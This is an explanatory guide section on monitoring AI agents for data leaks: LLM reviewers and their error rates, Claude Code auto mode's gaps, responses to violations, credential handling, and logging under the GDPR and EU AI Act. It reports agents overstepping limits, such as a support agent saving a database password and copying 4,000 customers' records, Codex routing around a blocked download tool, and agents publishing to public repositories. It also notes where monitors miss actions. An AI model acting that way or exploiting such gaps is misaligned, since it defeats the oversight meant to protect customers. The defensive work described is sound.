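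Requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alert also reduces false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* does this, and its confirmed false alarms stay near zero. However, this kind of monitor can miss violations that leave only one kind of evidence. If the support agent had written its password file and done nothing else unusual, the monitor might not have raised an alert.

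The retailer also can't assume that people will pick out the 18 real alerts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on a made-up project and had less reason to be careful than a security analyst would, but an analyst who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms is in a similar position.

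### Review by a second language model

A second model can read the traces instead. Given the organisation's policy and the record of a session, it assesses whether the agent handled data improperly and identifies the step that shows it. It can consider context, which a count leaves out, such as whether the manager asked for all 4,000 customers.

The most detailed measurement of such a reviewer on data handling found many false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check a reviewer's verdicts on 855 pairs of email replies, where one reply in each pair was written with the agent's memory and the other without it. Among the replies written with memory, the reviewer caught 61 of 62 confidentiality breaches (recall 0.98) but also raised 95 false alarms (precision 0.39). The reviewer did far worse on confidentiality than on any other category.

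Across all categories, about half of the disagreements arose because the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 3.5, treated ordinary professional work as a violation. In another fifth, it cited information that wasn't in the reply. In one case, it flagged the agent for revealing details about a patient, Thomas Davis, whom the reply never mentioned. It also flagged a case in which a student received his own academic record. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is now an old model, so current ones may do better.

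Other studies report better agreement with people. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a reviewer and human annotators agreed on whether an agent had leaked anything in 92% of 50 tasks, and on 95.5% of 157 pieces of protected information. *PrivAct* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for a small older model, Mistral-7B, so the age of Claude Sonnet 3.5 can't fully explain its false alarms. *AgentCIScope* attributes its result largely to clear "privacy contracts", which specify for the reviewer what the agent must protect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' reviewer worked from general definitions, such as leaking information from one person to another. If that difference explains the gap, writing precise rules should also reduce false alarms.

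Agreement can be a misleading measure, though. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a reviewer and a rule-based check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. The question was whether tool results supported the agent's answers, but the arithmetic applies to any rare finding. The reviewer said yes to 6.4% of answers and the check to 20.9%. Two judges who gave those shares of answers at random would agree 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

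κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

*AgentCIScope* reports a kappa of 0.83 for whole tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was therefore well above chance, though 50 tasks is a small sample.

### Reviewers in daily use

In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude Code's actions before they run. Boris Cherny recommended it to users worried about saved approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic later reported that the reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands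 in its experiment with paid testers. All of these results come from Anthropic, which develops Claude Code.

The reviewer's quick first check flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second check, which writes out its reasoning, examines only the calls the first one flags. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but treated a vague request as consent.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions in tasks such as clearing out old files, and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the test designers made the requests ambiguous on purpose and another Claude model did much of the labelling. But 93 of the 253 actions never reached auto mode's reviewer.

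Auto mode lets Claude Code read files, and write files inside the project folder, without consulting the reviewer. A password file like the support agent's would therefore go unreviewed if it were written inside that folder. Auto mode does block an agent that searches configuration files for other people's tokens after a login fails.

Uber reviews agent sessions after the fact, using a system described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) that handles more than 10,000 sessions a day. A thorough review of every event would cost too much, so one model screens everything and a second investigates whatever the first finds suspicious. The second model can look up a tool's source code and the company's policies. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks and detected 67% of 42 attacks. A true false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce no alarms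 in 260 tasks about 7% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a hundred false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The paper also reports 97.2% precision for credentials, but that figure is for a check, separate from the two models, that blocks credentials before they leave.

A second model is most useful when something else has already reduced the number of alerts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' reviewer wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that did not breach confidentiality. At the same error rate on the retailer's 2,018 alerts, it would pass on about 18 real ones and 240 false ones. If it reviewed only the 38 alerts left after tracing, it would pass on 18 real ones and two or three false ones. These estimates assume that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the monitor's. This is optimistic because an unusual but legitimate session could easily confuse both.

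### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer needs the agent's trace, which contains the personal data and credentials the agent handles. Uber's sensor collects users' prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the arguments and results of its tool calls, and sends them to a central system every hour. If the retailer did the same, any customer details or passwords in its agents' context windows would also be stored in the central system. If an outside company ran the reviewing model, the retailer would be disclosing them to that company too. Sending prompts also carries risks, as the Dragos experiment showed.

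Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes tool results mainly so that hostile text in them can't influence the reviewer's decision, but this also keeps out most of the data an agent reads. For the support agent's copy, the reviewer would receive the SQL statement but not the customer data or the row count, so it couldn't distinguish a copy of 4,000 customers' records from a copy of 40. The password would still reach the reviewer if the agent put it in the call that wrote the configuration file.

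The retailer could have a recogniser replace passwords and personal details with labels such as "database password" before the review. Generic labels made agents fail at their tasks in Xia and Park's test, but a reviewer doesn't need the password itself to see that the agent wrote it to a file. Whatever the recogniser misses still reaches the reviewer, so the retailer should delete the reviewer's copy of the trace after the verdict.

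## Responding to a violation and keeping the evidence

A monitor that detects the database password in one of the support agent's tool calls can refuse the call, hold it for a person to review, remove the password, or let the call through and raise an alert. The retailer can also set up its tools so that the agent never has the password. The table applies these five responses to the agent's two violations.

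| Response | When it acts | Password file | Copy of 4,000 rows | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | Before the action | The agent can't write it | The agent can't make it | The task, if the agent has no other way to finish |
| Hold the call for a person | Before the action, after a wait | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Runs at night, and the reviewer's concentration |
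| Redact the value | Before the action | The file contains a label | No effect, because the call contains no customer details | Any program that needs the real value |
| Substitute a reference | Before the session | The file contains a harmless name | No effect | Tools that can't look up the reference |
| Alert afterwards | After the action | Readable until someone acts | Stays until someone deletes it | Nothing |

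In a survey by the vendor Gravitee, cited in Cybersecurity Law Report's *AI Agent Security*, 70% of respondents had discovered incidents by reviewing records afterwards.

The choice depends mainly on what the retailer can undo. It can delete the new table an hour later with little harm done, so it could allow the copy, require a scheduled deletion and send an alert. It can't undo someone reading the password, so refusal is the better response to the file. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Spanish regulator AEPD, similarly says a person should approve irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, before the agent carries them out.

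The retailer also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. *Agentao* recommends "fail-closed" execution for irreversible actions, which means they run only if the check has succeeded. If the retailer applied this to every tool call, an outage of the monitor would stop all its agents. Applying it only to calls that write files or send data out would keep most of the benefit.

### A refusal needs a permitted alternative

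A refusal blocks one route to a goal, but the agent still has the goal and may try another route. In two cases from earlier sections, Codex switched to a second download tool after Sophos blocked the first, and the PixelLeak agents created public repositories when private ones didn't work. These cases suggest that agents don't always comply when blocked, although Liv Porter of Gray Swan, a company that tests agents, told Cybersecurity Law Report that an agent will comply if it sees that it can't behave in a certain way.

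From a bare "permission denied", the model can't tell whether the action is forbidden or the tool is broken, and trying another tool is the right reaction to a broken one. The refusal should give the reason and a permitted way to reach the same goal. For the password file, the message could be: "Not saved, because the text contains a database password. To connect in a later session, use the connection name `refunds_db`." It should not repeat the password, because the message goes into the context window and probably into the log.

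The alternative also has to work. The PixelLeak agents had a permitted place for their screenshots, but the reviewers couldn't see the screenshots there. If the retailer's approved work area is too small for 300 complaints, the agent will likewise have a reason to use another location.

Sometimes an agent has no acceptable way to reach its goal, for example when a hostile complaint has asked for the password. The retailer could then use what AEPD calls a circuit breaker, which automatically stops an agent when a set condition is met. Ending the session after three refusals under the same rule would keep the agent from searching at length for a way around that rule, but would also end some legitimate tasks. The log should include the refused attempts, because they may be the only sign that the agent had read something hostile.

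### Approval requests that nobody reads

Holding an agent's call for human review works well if it happens rarely. Suppose, with the invented figures from the previous section, that 2,000 writes a day contain customer data or credentials and 20 of them are violations. If the retailer holds all 2,000, reading them properly at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours a day. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, finishes early and gets no complaints from colleagues waiting for their agents. Nothing happens immediately after a wrong approval, so the reviewer has no chance to learn from it.

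This is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts. Asking more often can therefore make each answer less reliable. A "don't ask again" button reduces the number of requests, but in Claude Code it also created the files of saved commands that leaked passwords.

The retailer could instead ask once per task and set limits. The manager might approve a working table of up to 300 complainants until six o'clock, and the monitor would ask again only if the agent exceeded either limit. The request should describe what the action would do, because "copy 4,000 customers, of whom 3,700 have made no complaint" is much easier to judge than a SQL statement.

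The request also has to reach someone who can refuse it. AEPD lists what a human reviewer needs, including the authority to change the outcome, relevant training, independence and enough time for each decision. It recommends regular audits of whether the supervision works. The retailer could do this by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that breaks the rules and counting how many reviewers reject it. AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the supervisor for faults in the system's design, which is tempting when the log shows that a named person approved the request.

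### Keeping the value away from the agent

Redaction removes a sensitive value and lets the rest of the call continue, so it suits text that doesn't need the value. Porter described an email and calendar agent that answered an invitation by pasting the contents of ten emails into the invitation's agenda field, including credit card numbers and an offer letter. A recogniser could easily have removed the card numbers, and the invitation would still have worked. The offer letter would have been harder to catch because offer letters have no fixed format.

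Redaction works badly for the password file. If the monitor replaces the password with "[database password]", the file is safe, but the next session can't connect and the agent may look for the password elsewhere.

A reference solves this by letting the agent use a credential that it never receives:

1. The agent calls the database tool with a SQL statement and the connection name `refunds_db`.
2. The tool, which runs outside the model, checks that this agent may use that connection.
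3. The tool fetches the password from the secrets manager and logs in.
4. The tool returns the query's result to the agent without the password.

The agent can save `refunds_db` in a file, a memory note or a transcript, and someone who reads it there still can't log in. The manager also gets a run that starts automatically the next day.

The same method can protect personal data. Joe McCarron of Skyflow, which sells such software, told Cybersecurity Law Report that a tool can reveal a card number only when an agent submits a payment. In the same article, Jey Kumarasamy of the law firm ZwillGen cautions that placeholders can make agents less useful. Xia and Park similarly found that generic labels ruined most tasks, while realistic substitutes did not. For the refund summary, the agent could use a placeholder for each email address, but it would need the text of the complaints.

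References have three main weaknesses. They control who knows the password, but the agent can still copy 4,000 rows through the connection. A tool may print the password in an error message, so the retailer needs to redact tool output. The tool can also fetch every password its agents use, so an attacker would gain more by breaking into it than by finding one file.

### Cleaning up after the support agent

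Suppose none of these measures was in place. The agent created `refund_work` at 14:02 on 1 March and wrote the password file at 14:09, and an analyst opened the alert at 15:30. The analyst should first pause the agent, restrict access to the file and the table, and record who had been able to read them. The order of the remaining steps also matters.

The retailer should **replace the password** before deleting the file, because deletion doesn't stop anyone who has already read the file from using the password. If the agent has its own database account, the retailer can change the password at once. If the website shares the account, as with `crm_app`, the retailer would have to create a second account, move the website to it and then disable the old one.

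In PostgreSQL, changing a password doesn't close open connections, so an administrator has to close them separately. PostgreSQL's manual warns that the server may log a new password typed in plain text into the `ALTER ROLE` command. The `\password` command in PostgreSQL's own client avoids this by converting the password before sending it. The new password should be random, because someone who has read "Summer2026!" might well try "Autumn2026!". The retailer also has to change whatever made the agent save the old password, or the agent may save the new one that night.

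To find out whether anyone used the password, the analyst looks for logins to that account from unfamiliar machines or at unusual times between 14:09 and when the old password stopped working. The analyst then checks which tables those logins read. PostgreSQL doesn't log connections by default, and pgAudit logs reads only if someone has turned on read logging. Without those records, the retailer can't show that nobody used the password.

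The analyst should also search other files for copies of the password. This is easier after the password has been replaced, because the old one no longer works and investigators can safely enter it into a search tool.

Before deleting the table, the analyst records its columns, row count, owner and permissions, along with the session that created it. If someone may have read the table, the retailer also needs to know which customers were in it. A list of customer numbers is enough, so the analyst doesn't need to keep the complaints and email addresses as evidence.

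PostgreSQL won't delete a table while a view (a saved query) depends on it, and it names the view. It doesn't warn about other tables or spreadsheets made from that table, so the analyst has to find those through the lineage record or the audit log.

**Memory, logs and backups need checking.** The agent may have saved a note that the `refund_work` table contains the refund data, and it might recreate the table next session if it finds it missing. AEPD recommends searching agents' long-term memory for unnecessary credentials and deleting them. The password may also be in the framework's trace, the proxy's log, the saved transcript and the model provider's records. Those copies of the password are harmless now, but any customer details stored beside them are still a risk.

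If a backup ran before the deletion, it contains the table. Editing a backup is often impractical, so the retailer can let it expire on schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if anyone restores it. Without that list, restoring the backup in April would bring the table back, and the monitor might treat it as an old table that someone had already dealt with.

### Short-lived credentials

The clean-up depends on someone noticing the file. If the monitor misses it, the password stays exposed until someone changes it, which may never happen.

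Suppose the retailer changes its password every 90 days, so a leak at a random time has 45 days, or 1,080 hours, left on average. The monitor detects 90% of leaks, and someone replaces the password within an hour of each detection. The average exposure is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,080 ≈ 109 hours

Of those 109 hours, 108 come from the leaks the monitor missed. Raising its recall to 95% would reduce the average to about 55 hours. If the database tool instead used tokens that expire after an hour, a leaked token would stay valid for another half hour on average, even without a monitor.

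Limiting what a credential can do also helps. A token that can only read recent complaints would be little use to someone who wanted the whole customer list. In Cybersecurity Law Report, Kumarasamy recommends credentials that are short-lived and narrow in scope.

A token that expires after an hour still leaves enough time for a thief as quick as the one ai.rud.is observed in Tokyo, since a program could copy 4,000 rows in less than a second. If the agent holds a refresh token or a permanent key that it exchanges for new tokens, that credential needs the same protection the password needed before. It is better stored in the database tool than in the agent's folder.

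### The monitor's log is another store

An investigation like this one needs detailed records, but the most detailed record would contain the password and many customers' details. Lee (2026), in *Securing AI Agents*, calls the result a store of shadow data. In his example, a support agent answers a question about a bill by retrieving the customer's record, which has a full card number in an old notes field. The agent never uses the number, but it goes into the log with the rest of the record, where anyone with access can search for it.

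Lee recommends logging descriptions of events by default and masking sensitive values before logging them. His sample entry shows the tool, the user's role and the fact that a filter found and masked personal data. He considers this enough to prove compliance, but it isn't, because the entry doesn't show what the filter missed. A filter with the 75% recall that Presidio had on AudAgent's easier test would leave 250 of every 1,000 sensitive values unmasked in the log. Lee's article is also built around a product from Sumo Logic, which sells log analysis.

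AEPD also identifies a problem with logging components that serve several purposes. If the retailer uses one language model for refunds, marketing and staff matters, the model's log combines information that the retailer is supposed to keep apart. The guide recommends that such a component record only the source and type of each request. Each activity then keeps its own log of the content, with its own access rules and deletion date.

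### Full content, redacted content and keyed hashes

The retailer has three main options for the content of a tool call. It can keep the full text, or replace each recognised value with a label such as "email address". It can also discard the text and keep only a keyed hash of each recognised value, along with the value's type. They answer different questions:

| Question | Full content | Redacted content | Keyed hashes |
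|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent write a password to the file? | Yes | Yes, if the recogniser found it | Yes, if the recogniser found it |
| Which password was it? | Yes | Only if the label names it | Yes, by hashing the retailer's known passwords and comparing |
| Did this customer's phone number appear? | Yes | No | Yes, if the format is the same |
| Did the same value appear in another session? | Yes | No | Yes, if both sessions used the same key |
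| What text led the agent to act? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Did the recogniser miss anything? | Yes | Yes, since missed values are still in the text | No |

None of the three can show which customers were in `refund_work`, because the customers' details never passed through a tool call. The retailer needs the table itself or the lineage record to identify them.

If each label in the redacted text includes a short keyed hash, such as "email address 7f3a", an investigator can read what happened and follow one customer through several sessions. This reduces privacy, because anyone with the log can see that the same unnamed customer complained nine times. Changing the key every month would limit this profiling, but it would also prevent investigators from matching customers across months.

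### Reversing the hash of a phone number

The hash has to be keyed because an ordinary one barely protects a phone number. A ten-digit number has only 10¹⁰ possible values, so an attacker can hash every one and look for a match. At ten million hashes a second, which a laptop can manage, this takes:

10¹⁰ / 10⁷ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second can hash every possible ten-digit phone number in one second. The attacker can also save the results, so a single search is enough to recover every hashed phone number in the log.

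Salting, which adds a different random value to each number before hashing, makes the saved results useless. But if the log stores the random value beside the hash, the attacker can repeat the search for each entry. Doing this for 4,000 customers would take the graphics card a little over an hour.

The secret key in a keyed hash is typically 256 random bits long. Without it, an attacker can't hash candidate numbers to compare with the hashes in the log. Anyone with the key can still run the same search as before, so the retailer should keep it separate from the log, in a small service that hashes values on request and records who asked.

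A keyed hash doesn't exempt the log from data protection law either. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains draft guidelines on anonymisation published in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for an organisation that has the means to identify people and anonymous for an independent recipient that realistically cannot. A processor, which handles data on another organisation's instructions, is treated the same way as that organisation. The hashed log would therefore be personal data for the retailer, and also for a company that stores it on the retailer's behalf without the key. The consultation ended on 30 October, and the final text may differ.

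### How long to keep the log

Lee suggests setting retention periods by purpose, with a short one for debugging logs, a longer one for overall quality statistics, and tight control of audit events. The periods have to fit the rules that the monitor enforces. If the retailer deletes the full text of each session after seven days, an alert about a 30-day-old copy arrives more than three weeks after the original session's text was deleted. The retailer could keep the full text for a week, the redacted text for 60 days and the basic entries for longer. When an alert concerns a session, the retailer should suspend deletion for that session until the investigation ends.

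The evidence is also more convincing if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. One method links the entries in a chain, in which each hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, eᵢ is the new entry and ∥ joins two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 31, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change, since otherwise they could recompute the whole chain.

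The retailer has a duty to delete personal data, but removing an entry from the chain breaks it. If the retailer stores the content elsewhere and chains only a keyed hash of it, it can delete the content on schedule and keep the chain intact.

### Breach notification under the GDPR

European law requires organisations to limit what they store and to explain what happened to it. The GDPR's storage limitation principle is a reason to keep logs small. But Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, which is hard to maintain without records, and Article 33 sets a deadline for reporting breaches.

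The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Keeping an unnecessary table that no unauthorised person could open may violate storage limitation without being a breach in this sense. If someone used the password from the file to read customers' complaints, that is clearly a breach.

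The controller must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation counts as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Suppose the analyst opens the alert at 15:30 on 1 March and establishes at 11:00 the next day that a stranger has logged in and read `customers`. The 72 hours, which include weekends, would then normally end at 11:00 on 5 March. The retailer can't gain time by leaving the alert unread, because under the guidelines it should also investigate promptly.

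The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken, and where possible give the approximate number of people and records affected. The retailer may supply missing details later. If it logged which records were read, it might be able to report that the stranger saw 60 complaints, but otherwise it may have to assume that all 4,000 customers were affected. In that case, if the risk to them is high, Article 34 requires the retailer to tell all of them too. The retailer must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

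An outside company that runs the agent as a processor must inform the retailer of a breach without undue delay. A contract that gives the retailer access to the agent's logs would save both companies a lot of time.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires otherwise.

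Article 12 requires logging only for high-risk systems, and only of relevant events. Cybersecurity Law Report goes further than the text in suggesting that companies may need to log all autonomous decisions to comply. An agent that summarises refund complaints would probably not be high-risk, while one that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit normally would be. Article 12 doesn't generally require the full content of every tool call. A high-risk agent's operator could keep basic log entries for six months and delete the customers' text much earlier, as long as the remaining entries still explain the events.

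These duties, originally due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, have not started yet. The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May to amend the Act (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), and the amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the main legal reasons to keep an agent's log in Europe are the GDPR's duties of security and accountability for personal data, which already apply.

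### What regulators have published about agents

Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists documents from four data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report in November 2025. In 2026, the UK's ICO published a report on 8 January, Spain's AEPD issued guidance on 18 February, and Turkey's KVKK issued guidance on 12 March. A law firm's summary on Mondaq includes access controls, logging and monitoring among the tasks that follow from the Turkish guidance.

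The ICO became more specific on 8 October, when it opened a call for evidence on agents. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It expects approval thresholds proportionate to what the agent can do with personal data, and it points to logging as a way to reconstruct unexpected behaviour. It also questions whether a general explanation before a task starts is enough, since an agent may use different sources and recipients each time. For decisions with significant effects on people, a human check at one step of a long automated process may not count as meaningful involvement.

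The ICO also confirmed enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that agents had bypassed protections and accessed outside systems. It said that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

Detailed British rules are still to come. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says that the ICO will publish guidance in spring 2027. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The AEPD's document gives the most practical advice on logs of those available now. It recommends strict retention periods for each category of data but leaves the number of days to the organisation, so the retailer must choose its own periods and be able to justify them.

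### Monitoring the people who use agents

An agent's log also records its users' behavior. It shows when a manager started work, how often she changed her mind and what she asked for help with, perhaps including a letter to her doctor. AEPD warns that such logs can turn into "hyper-surveillance" that goes beyond what privacy and security require. It recommends collecting only what is needed for traceability and security, replacing users' names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates.

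European human rights law also limits how much an employer can monitor employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages on an account he had set up for work. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other things, they had not established whether the employer had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

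The retailer should therefore tell employees what the agent's log contains, who can read it and for how long. It shouldn't use the log to rank employees by speed, because it keeps the log to find exposed data and a different purpose needs its own justification. The monitor can work with pseudonyms until an alert requires someone to speak to the manager, and the retailer could require two people to agree before revealing her name. AEPD adds that users may have a right to see the log of their own prompts, so the retailer needs to be able to find one person's entries without showing her everyone else's.

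The limit is hardest to set for employees' own accounts. After PixelLeak, Glow advised companies to check the personal GitHub accounts of everyone who contributes to their code. The retailer can search the public pages of those accounts for its own screenshots, preferably after telling its developers. It has a much weaker case for collecting anything else on those pages, and no case for asking developers for their passwords.
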